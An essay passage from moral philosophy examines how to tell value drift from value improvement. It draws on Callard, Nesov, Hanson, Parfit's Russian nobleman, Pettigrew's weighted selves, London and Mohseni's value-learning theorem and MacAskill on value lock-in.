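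In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of the book, Callard takes up a dilemma that owes much to the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old values, it isn't really new. If it doesn't, the person acquired it by accident and can't claim to have created it. Callard rejects the choice, because a music student can have a partial and inadequate grasp of what is good about music and improve it through her own work. The student keeps trying to get it right without knowing exactly what that would be.

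The two halves of this dilemma closely resemble improvement and drift. If the new value follows from the student's old ones, it was already among her idealised values, and she improves by acquiring it. Otherwise, acquiring it seems to require her idealised values to change. Callard's answer therefore suggests that aspiration might be a third kind of change, in which a person's values neither contained the new value nor excluded it.

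Choosing among several possible end points that are already within a person's range is neither drift nor improvement. Suppose that reflection could have led the student to devote herself to music or to mathematics, depending on which she took up first. By practising the piano for years, she settles on one of the end points that were already open to her. But if every acceptable procedure would have led her to music, her practice was an ordinary improvement. If none would have, and the years of practice changed what she would conclude on reflection, she drifted, however hard she worked.

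So aspiration describes how someone changes, and the result can be any of the three. Callard would probably resist part of this conclusion. In another chapter, *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, she treats aspiration as a kind of learning and argues that nobody can learn what isn't there. If there is nothing of value in being a gangster, nobody can aspire to be one, even if they pursue it for years. On this view, a person who succeeds in aspiring has come to see a real value, and a realist will say they have made progress even if their idealised values changed.

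That helps very little while the change is going on. A young recruit to a gang may admire an older member, copy his manner, and believe that he doesn't yet fully understand what the gang means by honour. Callard would deny that the recruit is aspiring, but he has the same struggles as the music student and the same confidence that there is something to learn.

Other people may judge better. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, Callard says that someone with the right expertise, who also knows the aspirant, can tell her to try harder or to give up. This is sensible for someone learning the piano, but the people with expertise in a way of life are mostly those who have already adopted it. Consulting them has the same problem as asking the vampires, since the older gangster would tell the recruit to try harder.

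The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* raises a more basic objection. It finds Callard's theory "more baffling than enlightening", even though the theory describes something real. According to the review, her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to take part in them. Real music students usually enjoy music from the start. If they already want more of something they partly enjoy, their case is closer to Clara's, since the value they acquire extends one they had.

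### How far to trust the signs

The best evidence of improvement is that a change repairs a fault the person could already recognise and alters little else. An outside influence could do this by luck, but most of the ways it could alter someone's values have nothing to do with their faults. To use invented figures again, suppose that 60 per cent of improvements repair such a fault and only 10 per cent of drifts do. Finding such a repair would then raise the probability of improvement from 50 to 86 per cent. It adds some support if the person could have stopped the process, or if they approved of the change beforehand and understood what was coming. Their approval afterwards adds the least support.

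Nobody knows the real figures, and it isn't clear how anyone could measure them. A doctor can find out how reliable a symptom is by checking later which patients had the disease, but we can check whether someone's values really improved only in cases like Alfred's, where every reasonable procedure gives the same answer. We can see how reliable the signs are in those cases, but we have to guess whether they are as reliable in difficult ones.

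A change that shows every sign of improvement can still be drift. Suppose Clara worries that her rule of honesty is too narrow and wants to become more honest. After weighing the arguments, she freely takes up a strict practice of never leaving anyone with a false impression. The practice fills the gap she had noticed, and she is glad of it afterwards. But if she had reflected from her old values, she would have settled on a milder rule that allowed polite silence. If she reflected now, after years of practice, she would settle on the strict rule. The signs concern her attitudes at particular times and how she changed, but drift depends on where these two processes of reflection would end, and she has gone through neither.

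We could avoid this gap by making one of the signs part of the idealisation procedure. For example, we could define a person's idealised values as whatever they would reach through changes they freely chose and could stop at any point. That sign would then guarantee improvement, but it would no longer be evidence of anything further. If Gandhi's pills met the condition, we would have to say that they brought him closer to his idealised values.

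Someone about to make a large change can still improve their evidence by first writing down what they think is wrong with their present values and what they would be sorry to lose. Before opening the novel, the altruist might write that he neglects his own health and that he never wants to become indifferent to strangers. If he starts sleeping properly after reading it, the change addresses a fault he had already seen in himself. But if he now thinks his worry about indifference was childish, he can tell from the note that the novel changed him more than he had wanted, though he may no longer see why that should concern him.

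## Should value drift be resisted?

The altruist can tell from his note that the novel changed him, but not whether he should have refused to read it. Some writers think people should protect their values from drift, while others think the wish to do so is confused.

Nesov argues in *Value Deathism* (2010) that value drift should be resisted. He was answering the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected human values to keep changing as they always have, and the economist Robin Hanson, who thought it "ok (if not ideal)" if our descendants' values differ from ours. Nesov compares this attitude to making peace with death. Because death seems almost impossible to avoid, people persuade themselves that it is an illusion or even a good thing. He replies that something can be very bad even if it is hard to prevent. If future people have different values, they will shape the world to suit them, and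 he thinks the result will be much worse by our values than it could have been.

People care about what happens after they die, and the argument relies on this. One commenter on the post wrote that nobody would accept $1,000 a year for life if their family would be tortured a minute after they died. Someone who wants no child to go hungry also wants this for children born in 2200, whether or not the adults of 2200 agree, so they have a reason to care who will be making decisions then.

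In a similar exchange, a defender of preserving values added that preserving them needn't stop anyone from developing. Our present values include views about which changes would be improvements, as when Giovanni wants to be rid of contradictions. People can change a great deal while keeping these views, but if they lose them, only luck would make their later changes improvements by their old standard.

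The other participant accepted most of this but denied that every future with drift is worse by present values. Such a future won't be ideal, but how good it is also depends on other things. Suppose we rate the best world our values could produce at 100. A society whose values had drifted a little, but which had cured most diseases, might reach 70. A society that kept its values by policing opinion so strictly that science stalled might reach only 40. By our present values, we should prefer the first. Nesov could agree, since he objected to people who deny that drift is a loss, and we can admit that it is one while accepting it to avoid a larger loss.

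Some of the disagreement is about which changes count as drift. A commenter on *Value Deathism* wanted future decisions to be made by people who had experienced the future and reflected on it. If an acceptable idealisation procedure would include that experience, the resulting changes needn't be drift. Another commenter suspected that most people who feel relaxed about drift are picturing descendants who understand our values better than we do. On this view, they find it hard to imagine a mind that wants something entirely different, and tend to think of a machine devoted to paperclips as a clever, eccentric person who might be reasoned with.

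### Do accidental origins make values less worth keeping?

One LessWrong writer argued that we should let values drift. On this view, a value is a habit of judging certain things good, and circumstances create such habits. Committed altruists care about altruism because of conditions in their lives, so if those conditions change, they should let it go. The writer suspected that people resist drift because they are attached to their current values and fear impermanence. The writer added that we would be troubled to find racists arranging incentives to keep one another racist despite contrary evidence.

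A critic replied that every value has causes, so the argument would count against all of them equally. Getting from "I might easily have valued something else" to "this value isn't worth protecting" also requires a value judgement about what is worth protecting, and someone who doesn't share that judgement has no reason to accept the conclusion. The critic compared a person's values to the winner of a race, who needn't agonise over the fact that somebody else could have won.

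The writer answered that the post was meant to explain why people oppose drift, not to tell them what to do. But the explanation may be correct without giving anyone a reason to stop opposing drift, since people can be right to avoid what they fear. Another reader pointed out that efforts to steer our values are among the causes that shape them. Giving up those efforts because values have causes would be like refusing to argue with someone because causes shape their mind too. A value's origin still matters when the person's other values discredit that origin, as Betty's would if she learned why she took up her cause.

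The comparison with racists supports a narrower conclusion than the writer wanted. Apart from the racism, their arrangement is wrong because it shields them from evidence, and people can resist drift without avoiding evidence. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum worried that seeing extreme inequality every day in the San Francisco Bay Area was wearing away the frustration it used to cause. No argument had persuaded this person that inequality mattered less. The original writer replied that someone whose values had really changed wouldn't be worried, but the worry may wear away too, so this is reassuring only while it lasts. Someone in that position who makes a point of reading about poverty is resisting drift by seeking evidence.

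### Should our ancestors have fixed their values?

Defenders of openness also appeal to history. If people in 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be respectable. Most of us are glad that they couldn't, so it seems we shouldn't want to make ours permanent.

This argument depends on values having improved since 1700, but any generation is likely to think its values are better than those of the past. A LessWrong post on moral progress discusses whether human values have improved or whether recent values are just more similar to ours than older ones are. A simple model shows how growing similarity to our values could look exactly like improvement.

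Suppose we could represent a society's values by a single number, and that each generation moves it one step up or down at the toss of a coin. Call the position after *t* generations *X*<sub>*t*</sub>, and let the present be generation *n*. The steps are independent and average zero, and each has a square of one, so the expected squared distance between then and now is

E[(*X*<sub>*n*</sub> − *X*<sub>*t*</sub>)²] = *n* − *t*.

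The typical distance between a past society's values and the present ones is the square root of the number of generations separating them, so it is 10 steps after 100 generations, 5 after 25 and 2 after 4. Historians in generation *n* would therefore see values gradually approaching their own. If the society had ended 10 steps above where it started, 55 of its 100 steps would have gone up and 45 down, and the historians could call the 55 reforms and the 45 relapses. The same formula applies to the future, so they would also predict that values will move away from theirs. Every generation would have reason to think it was the high point of history, even though values had only drifted at random.

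So the past looking worse the further back we go is poor evidence of progress. Comparing societies that developed separately would give better evidence. If a society's values moved one step each generation, with a 60 per cent chance of getting better and a 40 per cent chance of getting worse, societies would finish on average 20 steps higher after 100 generations, and about 97 in 100 would finish higher than they began. If the two chances were equal, fewer than half would. However, real societies copy each other, and a shared direction could come from shared psychology as easily as from moral insight.

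Another approach is to ask whether people in the past would have approved of the change if they had known the facts. According to the post, clear cases of progress mostly consist of better treatment for some people who used to be treated badly. On this view, almost everyone in history would have agreed that a slave is better off free if freeing them leaves society no worse off. Defenders of slavery usually claimed, falsely, that slaves benefited from it, or appealed to the benefits for others.

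Commenters raised two difficulties. The condition that freeing slaves costs nothing removes much of what was in dispute, because slaveholders would in fact lose the slaves' labour. Some people also valued the racial hierarchy for its own sake. On the eve of the American Civil War, Harris, a spokesman for Mississippi, declared that the state would rather its white population perish than accept equality with black people. If he meant it, learning how much slaves suffered would probably not have changed his mind.

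Other changes look more like drift than improvement. Many people of earlier centuries would be dismayed by how rarely we see our second cousins. They might agree that courts are fairer than duels and still despise us for letting officials defend our honour. One commenter replied that old and new customs serve the same deeper aims, which we can now pursue more successfully. That may be true of honour as a way to deter attackers, but people also came to value honour for its own sake, and an efficient police force would not make up for losing it.

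Whether the argument from history counts against resisting drift depends on why slavery ended. If informed reflection would have led our ancestors to abolition, they could have resisted drift and still abolished slavery, as long as they didn't freeze their current opinions. If reflection would have led people like Harris to keep slavery, their values had to drift before they could accept abolition. Harris's idealised values then gave him a reason to prevent that drift. We are glad he failed, but we are judging by our own values.

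If drift has tended to bring people closer to the moral truth, realists can also expect it to do so again. One forum commenter argued that a mixture of progress and random change would then be good on balance. In the model with the 60 per cent chance, the gain from the upward trend grows in proportion to the number of generations, but the random part grows only with the square root of that number, so the trend eventually outweighs it. Without a trend, values can drift arbitrarily far.

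Subjectivists don't believe there is a truth about values for drift to approach, so they can draw a more modest lesson from history. People in 1700 were sure of many things that they would have given up with better information, and we are probably in the same position. This is a good reason to leave room for correction, but not to welcome changes in what would count as a correction.

### Change that nobody steers

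Hanson later became much less relaxed about changing values. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he observes that people fear losing control of their deep values more than they fear damage to their memories or beliefs. Further experience may repair damaged memories or beliefs, but someone whose deep values have changed won't want the old ones back. Communities are cautious about far smaller changes. The United States, for example, won't switch to metric units. Yet communities let their deep values change quickly, because people copy whoever has prestige.

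Hanson lists changes he has seen in his own life, including more parental attention to children, declines in religion and patriotism, and wider acceptance of homosexuality. Nobody chose these changes, and nobody is responsible for evaluating them. He believes that most possible cultures would function badly and that strong selection once kept ours among those that functioned well. He thinks our culture is now moving away from that starting point with nothing to guide it.

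The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell are more hopeful about one kind of change, the extension of moral concern beyond one's own group. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that people tend to widen their concern when they are safe and prosperous, and to narrow it when disease or hostile outsiders threaten them. On this account, the widening has a cause and so isn't a random walk, but a long war or an epidemic could reverse it.

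Hanson is mainly concerned with whether a culture functions, whereas Buchanan and Powell are concerned with whether people treat each other better. A society can meet one standard and fail the other, since it might become very kind and then die out, or survive for centuries through cruelty. We can't use either standard to determine whether a change was drift in the strict sense.

As evidence on that question, Hanson says that older people already knew the arguments now given for the new values and rejected them at the time. This suggests that something other than new arguments changed people's minds. But the younger generation may have had relevant experiences that their elders lacked. Someone who had heard every argument for tolerating homosexuality might still have learned something by living next door to a gay couple.

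Hanson also accepts standard decision theory, in which agents revise their beliefs but never their basic preferences. To reconcile this with his own experience, he looks for a deeper value that stays the same, and suggests that people may just want their associates to respect them. If so, people who adopt new views on marriage or religion have only found a new way to earn respect, and their basic values haven't drifted. He doubts that many people would embrace this description of themselves. The desire for respect also couldn't guide a whole community, because everyone would be waiting to see what the others respected.

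### A person's values and the values that direct the world

The 2019 answer that defined "value drift" in the strict sense also distinguished a person's values from the values in charge of the world, such as those of an AI that controlled the world or of an idealised humanity able to act as one agent. The values in charge determine what happens to everyone.

Suppose a woman would, on reflection, want above all for poverty to end. If over the next thirty years she drifts into caring only about opera, there will be almost exactly as much poverty as if she hadn't, because poverty depends on governments, economies and millions of other people. Her idealised self therefore has little reason to prevent the drift, though her current self may hate the idea. Her idealised self might even approve, perhaps because it favours a world in which people change over their lives and differ from one another.

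An agent in charge of the world, by contrast, has a strong reason to keep its values stable, even if it lets individuals change as they like. If its values drifted, it would steer the world towards different outcomes, which would almost certainly be worse by its original idealised values. The people it governs may want its values to drift, and if it is cruel, they have good reason to.

The contrast works best for people who care about how the world goes, no matter who brings it about. But many values concern a person's own life. If a man who wants to be faithful to his wife stopped caring about fidelity, he would lose most of what he wants now, even though the total amount of fidelity in the world would barely change.

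It also assumes that one person's influence is small, which isn't true of a head of state or the founder of a large charity. Even for ordinary people, it assumes that they drift independently. One voter who stops caring about poverty makes no difference, but if the same cause affects ten million voters, the government may change course, even though no single voter's drift mattered. Hanson's examples are of this kind, because prestige moves many people in the same direction at once.

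Finally, the contrast between value drift and value improvement assumes that something is in charge of the world and has definite idealised values. At present, many governments, firms and movements pursue conflicting goals, and nobody could say what they would collectively value on reflection. Opposing drift in "the world's values" may therefore amount to supporting whichever group is now strongest.

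Another argument in the answer was that people's haphazard values are unlikely to favour exactly zero drift. Drift is one more thing that happens in the world, and people might like some of it. Someone replied that people may care about only a limited number of things for their own sake, and drift needn't be one of them. If it isn't, they would judge it entirely by its effects.

### The Russian nobleman

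Someone who expects to drift may try to bind their later self. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

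The person who received a promise can normally release the other from it, but there are exceptions, such as when his judgement is clouded. A friend who promised a smoker never to give him cigarettes can ignore his begging because addiction clouds his judgement, and Odysseus's crew were right to leave him tied to the mast. The Russian's judgement isn't clouded, so Parfit argues that if the Russian's wife still considers herself bound, she must believe that the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

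He thinks this belief can make sense. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival consists in continuities of body and mind, such as memory, intention and character, which hold to different degrees. A nation's survival is similar, which is why historians can divide one country's past into several successive nations. When the psychological connections become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife may then feel that giving in would betray the young man she married.

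A smoker's craving is a setback rather than drift, because his idealised values still favour giving up. A friend who refuses him a cigarette therefore serves the smoker's own standard. But if the Russian's cynicism would survive reflection, his values have drifted. His earlier and later selves then have different standards, and his wife can't serve both.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, gives reasons to doubt the wife's position. Parfit finds it plausible that nobody can bind a later self by a promise, just as nobody can bind another person. But if the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man has signed away somebody else's inheritance. The wife is also twenty years older, so she may be a new self whom the promise no longer binds. Her marriage vow may even have lapsed, in which case the document requires the consent of a wife who no longer exists. The husband, moreover,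 has lost only his socialism and keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, so he should also keep some of his right to release her from her promise.

In the 1984 version of the story, which Beck quotes, the young man asks his wife to regard the older man as his "corrupted later self". The word "corrupted" wasn't in the 1973 version, and a theory of successive selves can't justify it. Reversing the example shows this. A young landowner despises his peasants and fears that age will make him sentimental, so he signs a document that denies them any share of the land and makes his wife promise never to let him change it. After twenty years among the peasants, he is ashamed of himself and asks her to let him change the document. His ideals have changed as completely as the socialist's, but most readers will want his wife to break her promise.

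So before either wife decides, she should find out why her husband changed. The contemptuous landowner may have learned things about the peasants that would have moved his younger self too, if he had been willing to look. If so, he has improved, and holding him to the document would frustrate what his younger self would have wanted on reflection. The socialist may likewise have discovered that the transfer would ruin the peasants. If he has merely come to enjoy being rich, his wife has much more reason to refuse.

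Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, approaches the problem from the point of view of the person deciding whether to be bound. His character Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He would like to do this, but he expects that the retired Fernando will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves whose values all count. The utility of an option *X* is then a weighted sum,

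*U*(*X*) = α<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*X*) + α<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>(*X*),

if we leave out past selves and let 1 stand for the present self and 2 for the future one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the present Fernando rates signing at 10 and not signing at 4, and that the retired Fernando will rate them the other way round. If the present self has a weight of 0.6 and the future self 0.4, signing scores 7.6 and not signing 6.4, so he should sign. But if the retired Fernando will be so keen to keep the money that he rates not signing at 20, that option scores 10.4, so he shouldn't sign. Pettigrew thinks Fernando shouldn't give way to a future self merely because it has more extreme values. He therefore gives a self less weight the further its values are from the present ones. If the weights become 0.8 for the present self and 0.2 for the future self, signing scores 8.8 and not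 signing 7.2, so Fernando should sign after all.

This gives a plausible answer for Fernando, but the weights have the same weakness as Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence, which restricts a correction as much as a corruption of the same size. The landowner who despises his peasants could use the same calculation to justify preventing himself from later acting on sympathy for them. Pettigrew might accept this result, since he is describing what it is rational to choose given the values of one's various selves. Someone who wants to resist drift without resisting improvement needs a further reason to discount one future self and trust another.

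Pettigrew also has an example in which a change of values seems harmless. A cafeteria offers two menus. One starts with a pill that makes people love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, then serves the sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes them hate both, though the ice cream slightly less, then serves the ice cream. The first menu is obviously better, even though anyone who chooses it will wish the dessert were ice cream. But few people would take a pill that made them delighted by famine and then live through one. Changing our tastes to fit the dessert can give us what we want, because we want to enjoy it. But when we want other people not to starve, we don't want our own satisfaction, so a pill that made us satisfied with famine wouldn't give us what we want.

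### Does it pay to refine one's values?

London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under certain conditions, an agent who refines their values before acting can expect to do better than one who acts immediately. This might seem to settle part of the dispute in favour of openness. Decision theorists had long known that, similarly, free information about facts can't lower a rational agent's expected utility if, roughly, the agent's choices don't affect which facts hold.

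Refining one's values, in this sense, means dividing an option into more specific ones and evaluating each. Suppose the young Russian rates giving the land to the peasants at 10 and keeping it at 7. He hasn't considered whether each family should get its own plot or the village should own all the land together. He expects that, on reflection, he would rate one of these at 14 and the other at 6, but he doesn't know which. If he acted now, he would be equally likely to choose either, for an expected value of 10. If he thinks first, he can choose the one worth 14, an expected gain of 4.

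The proof generalises this. Let *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> be the utilities of the two finer options after reflection, and *q* the probability, strictly between 0 and 1, that someone carrying out the original option would carry out the first. Then

max(*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>) ≥ *qu*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*<sub>2</sub>,

and the left side is larger whenever the two utilities differ. London and Mohseni add two conditions. The agent's present rating of the original option must equal the rating they expect to give it after reflection, so they can't already foresee that it will look better or worse. They must also think it possible that the finer options will differ in value. Given these conditions, the expected utility of the best option after refinement is strictly higher than before.

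The basic theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by reflecting. If each round of reflection involves some loss and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the loss. If the Russian expects successive gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and loses 1.5 in each round, he should reflect twice and then act, for a net gain of 3. If he would lose 5 in each round, he should act at once.

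Refinement can also help people whose values differ. In another example from the paper, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and whatever one gets seems to be the other's loss. When they think about why they want it, they find that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so they can share it and both do better. Refinement doesn't help if two people are certain that one's gain will always be the other's loss, as in chess. But the example suggests that some people who want their own values to prevail may have less conflict with others than they think.

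London and Mohseni don't claim the theorem covers drift. They set aside experiences that transform people's preferences, and say the changes they model come from specifying commitments the agent already endorses. This restriction is essential. Suppose the Russian would, on reflection, rate separate plots at 14 and village ownership at 6, but a drug makes him rate them the other way round. His expectations beforehand could still be exactly the same, so both conditions hold. He then chooses village ownership. Compared with acting at once, he gains 4 by his new ratings, but loses 4 by the ratings he would have reached on reflection.

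The inequality holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The result favours refinement only because the agent has reason to trust the later ratings more than the earlier ones. If the Russian thinks there is a chance *p* that reflecting will reverse his ratings as the drug did, his expected gain by his original idealised values is 4(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 4 − 8*p*. If *p* is one in four, he can still expect to gain 2. If *p* is more than a half, he should give the land away without further thought. The theorem is a good reason to reflect when we trust the way we reflect, but it doesn't show whether to resist changes that might undermine that trust.

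### Locking in a whole society's values

All these arguments matter more when the values belong to a whole society and it has powerful ways to preserve them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. He describes how Confucianism, one of many rival schools in ancient China, gained official support under the Han dynasty and stayed influential for about two thousand years. He fears that advanced AI could make values far more durable, because people can copy software exactly and software need not age and die as rulers do.

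MacAskill thinks we should try to avoid making our present values permanent, since they probably contain serious mistakes, as those of every earlier society did. Nesov fears that our values will be lost, while MacAskill fears that people will be unable to correct them. These fears are compatible, since a society could drift into a cruel ideology and then make it permanent.

Both fears would be easier to address if we could block drift and let improvements through. In Giovanni's case, we could separate the two exactly, because reflection never changes *bj* + *as*, the weighted sum of his case judgement and his standard. A guardian who knew this could allow any change that left *a*, *b* and the sum the same, and forbid all others. Giovanni would be free to reflect, but his generous friends couldn't move his end point, and nobody could make him trust his case judgement more than his standard.

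If Giovanni wanted to see the film about the distant child, the guardian would forbid it because it would raise the sum from 0.28 to 0.30, even if the right idealisation procedure includes the facts in the film. A guardian told to allow all emotionally moving films would also allow propaganda. A real guardian also wouldn't know a person's equivalent of *a* and *b*, and a society has millions of people whose reflection may lead them to different values.

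A more practical approach is to protect the conditions in which people correct their mistakes, rather than their particular opinions. A constitution might protect free speech, for example, and make it hard for any faction to silence the rest. MacAskill notes that this is also a kind of lock-in, since it would fix some institutions and ideas in place to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. The institutions would have biases too. In an open debate, appealing ideas may spread faster than sound ones, and Hanson would expect people to follow the most prestigious speakers. Some drift would still occur, but later critics would at least have a chance to point it out.

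How cautious we should be depends partly on which errors we could undo. A society that wrongly rejects an improvement can adopt it later, as long as it keeps the ability to reconsider, but a society that drifts may no longer want to go back. That is a reason to delay large, irreversible changes. But if a society used the same reasoning to make its safeguards permanent, it could no longer adopt the improvements it had wrongly rejected.
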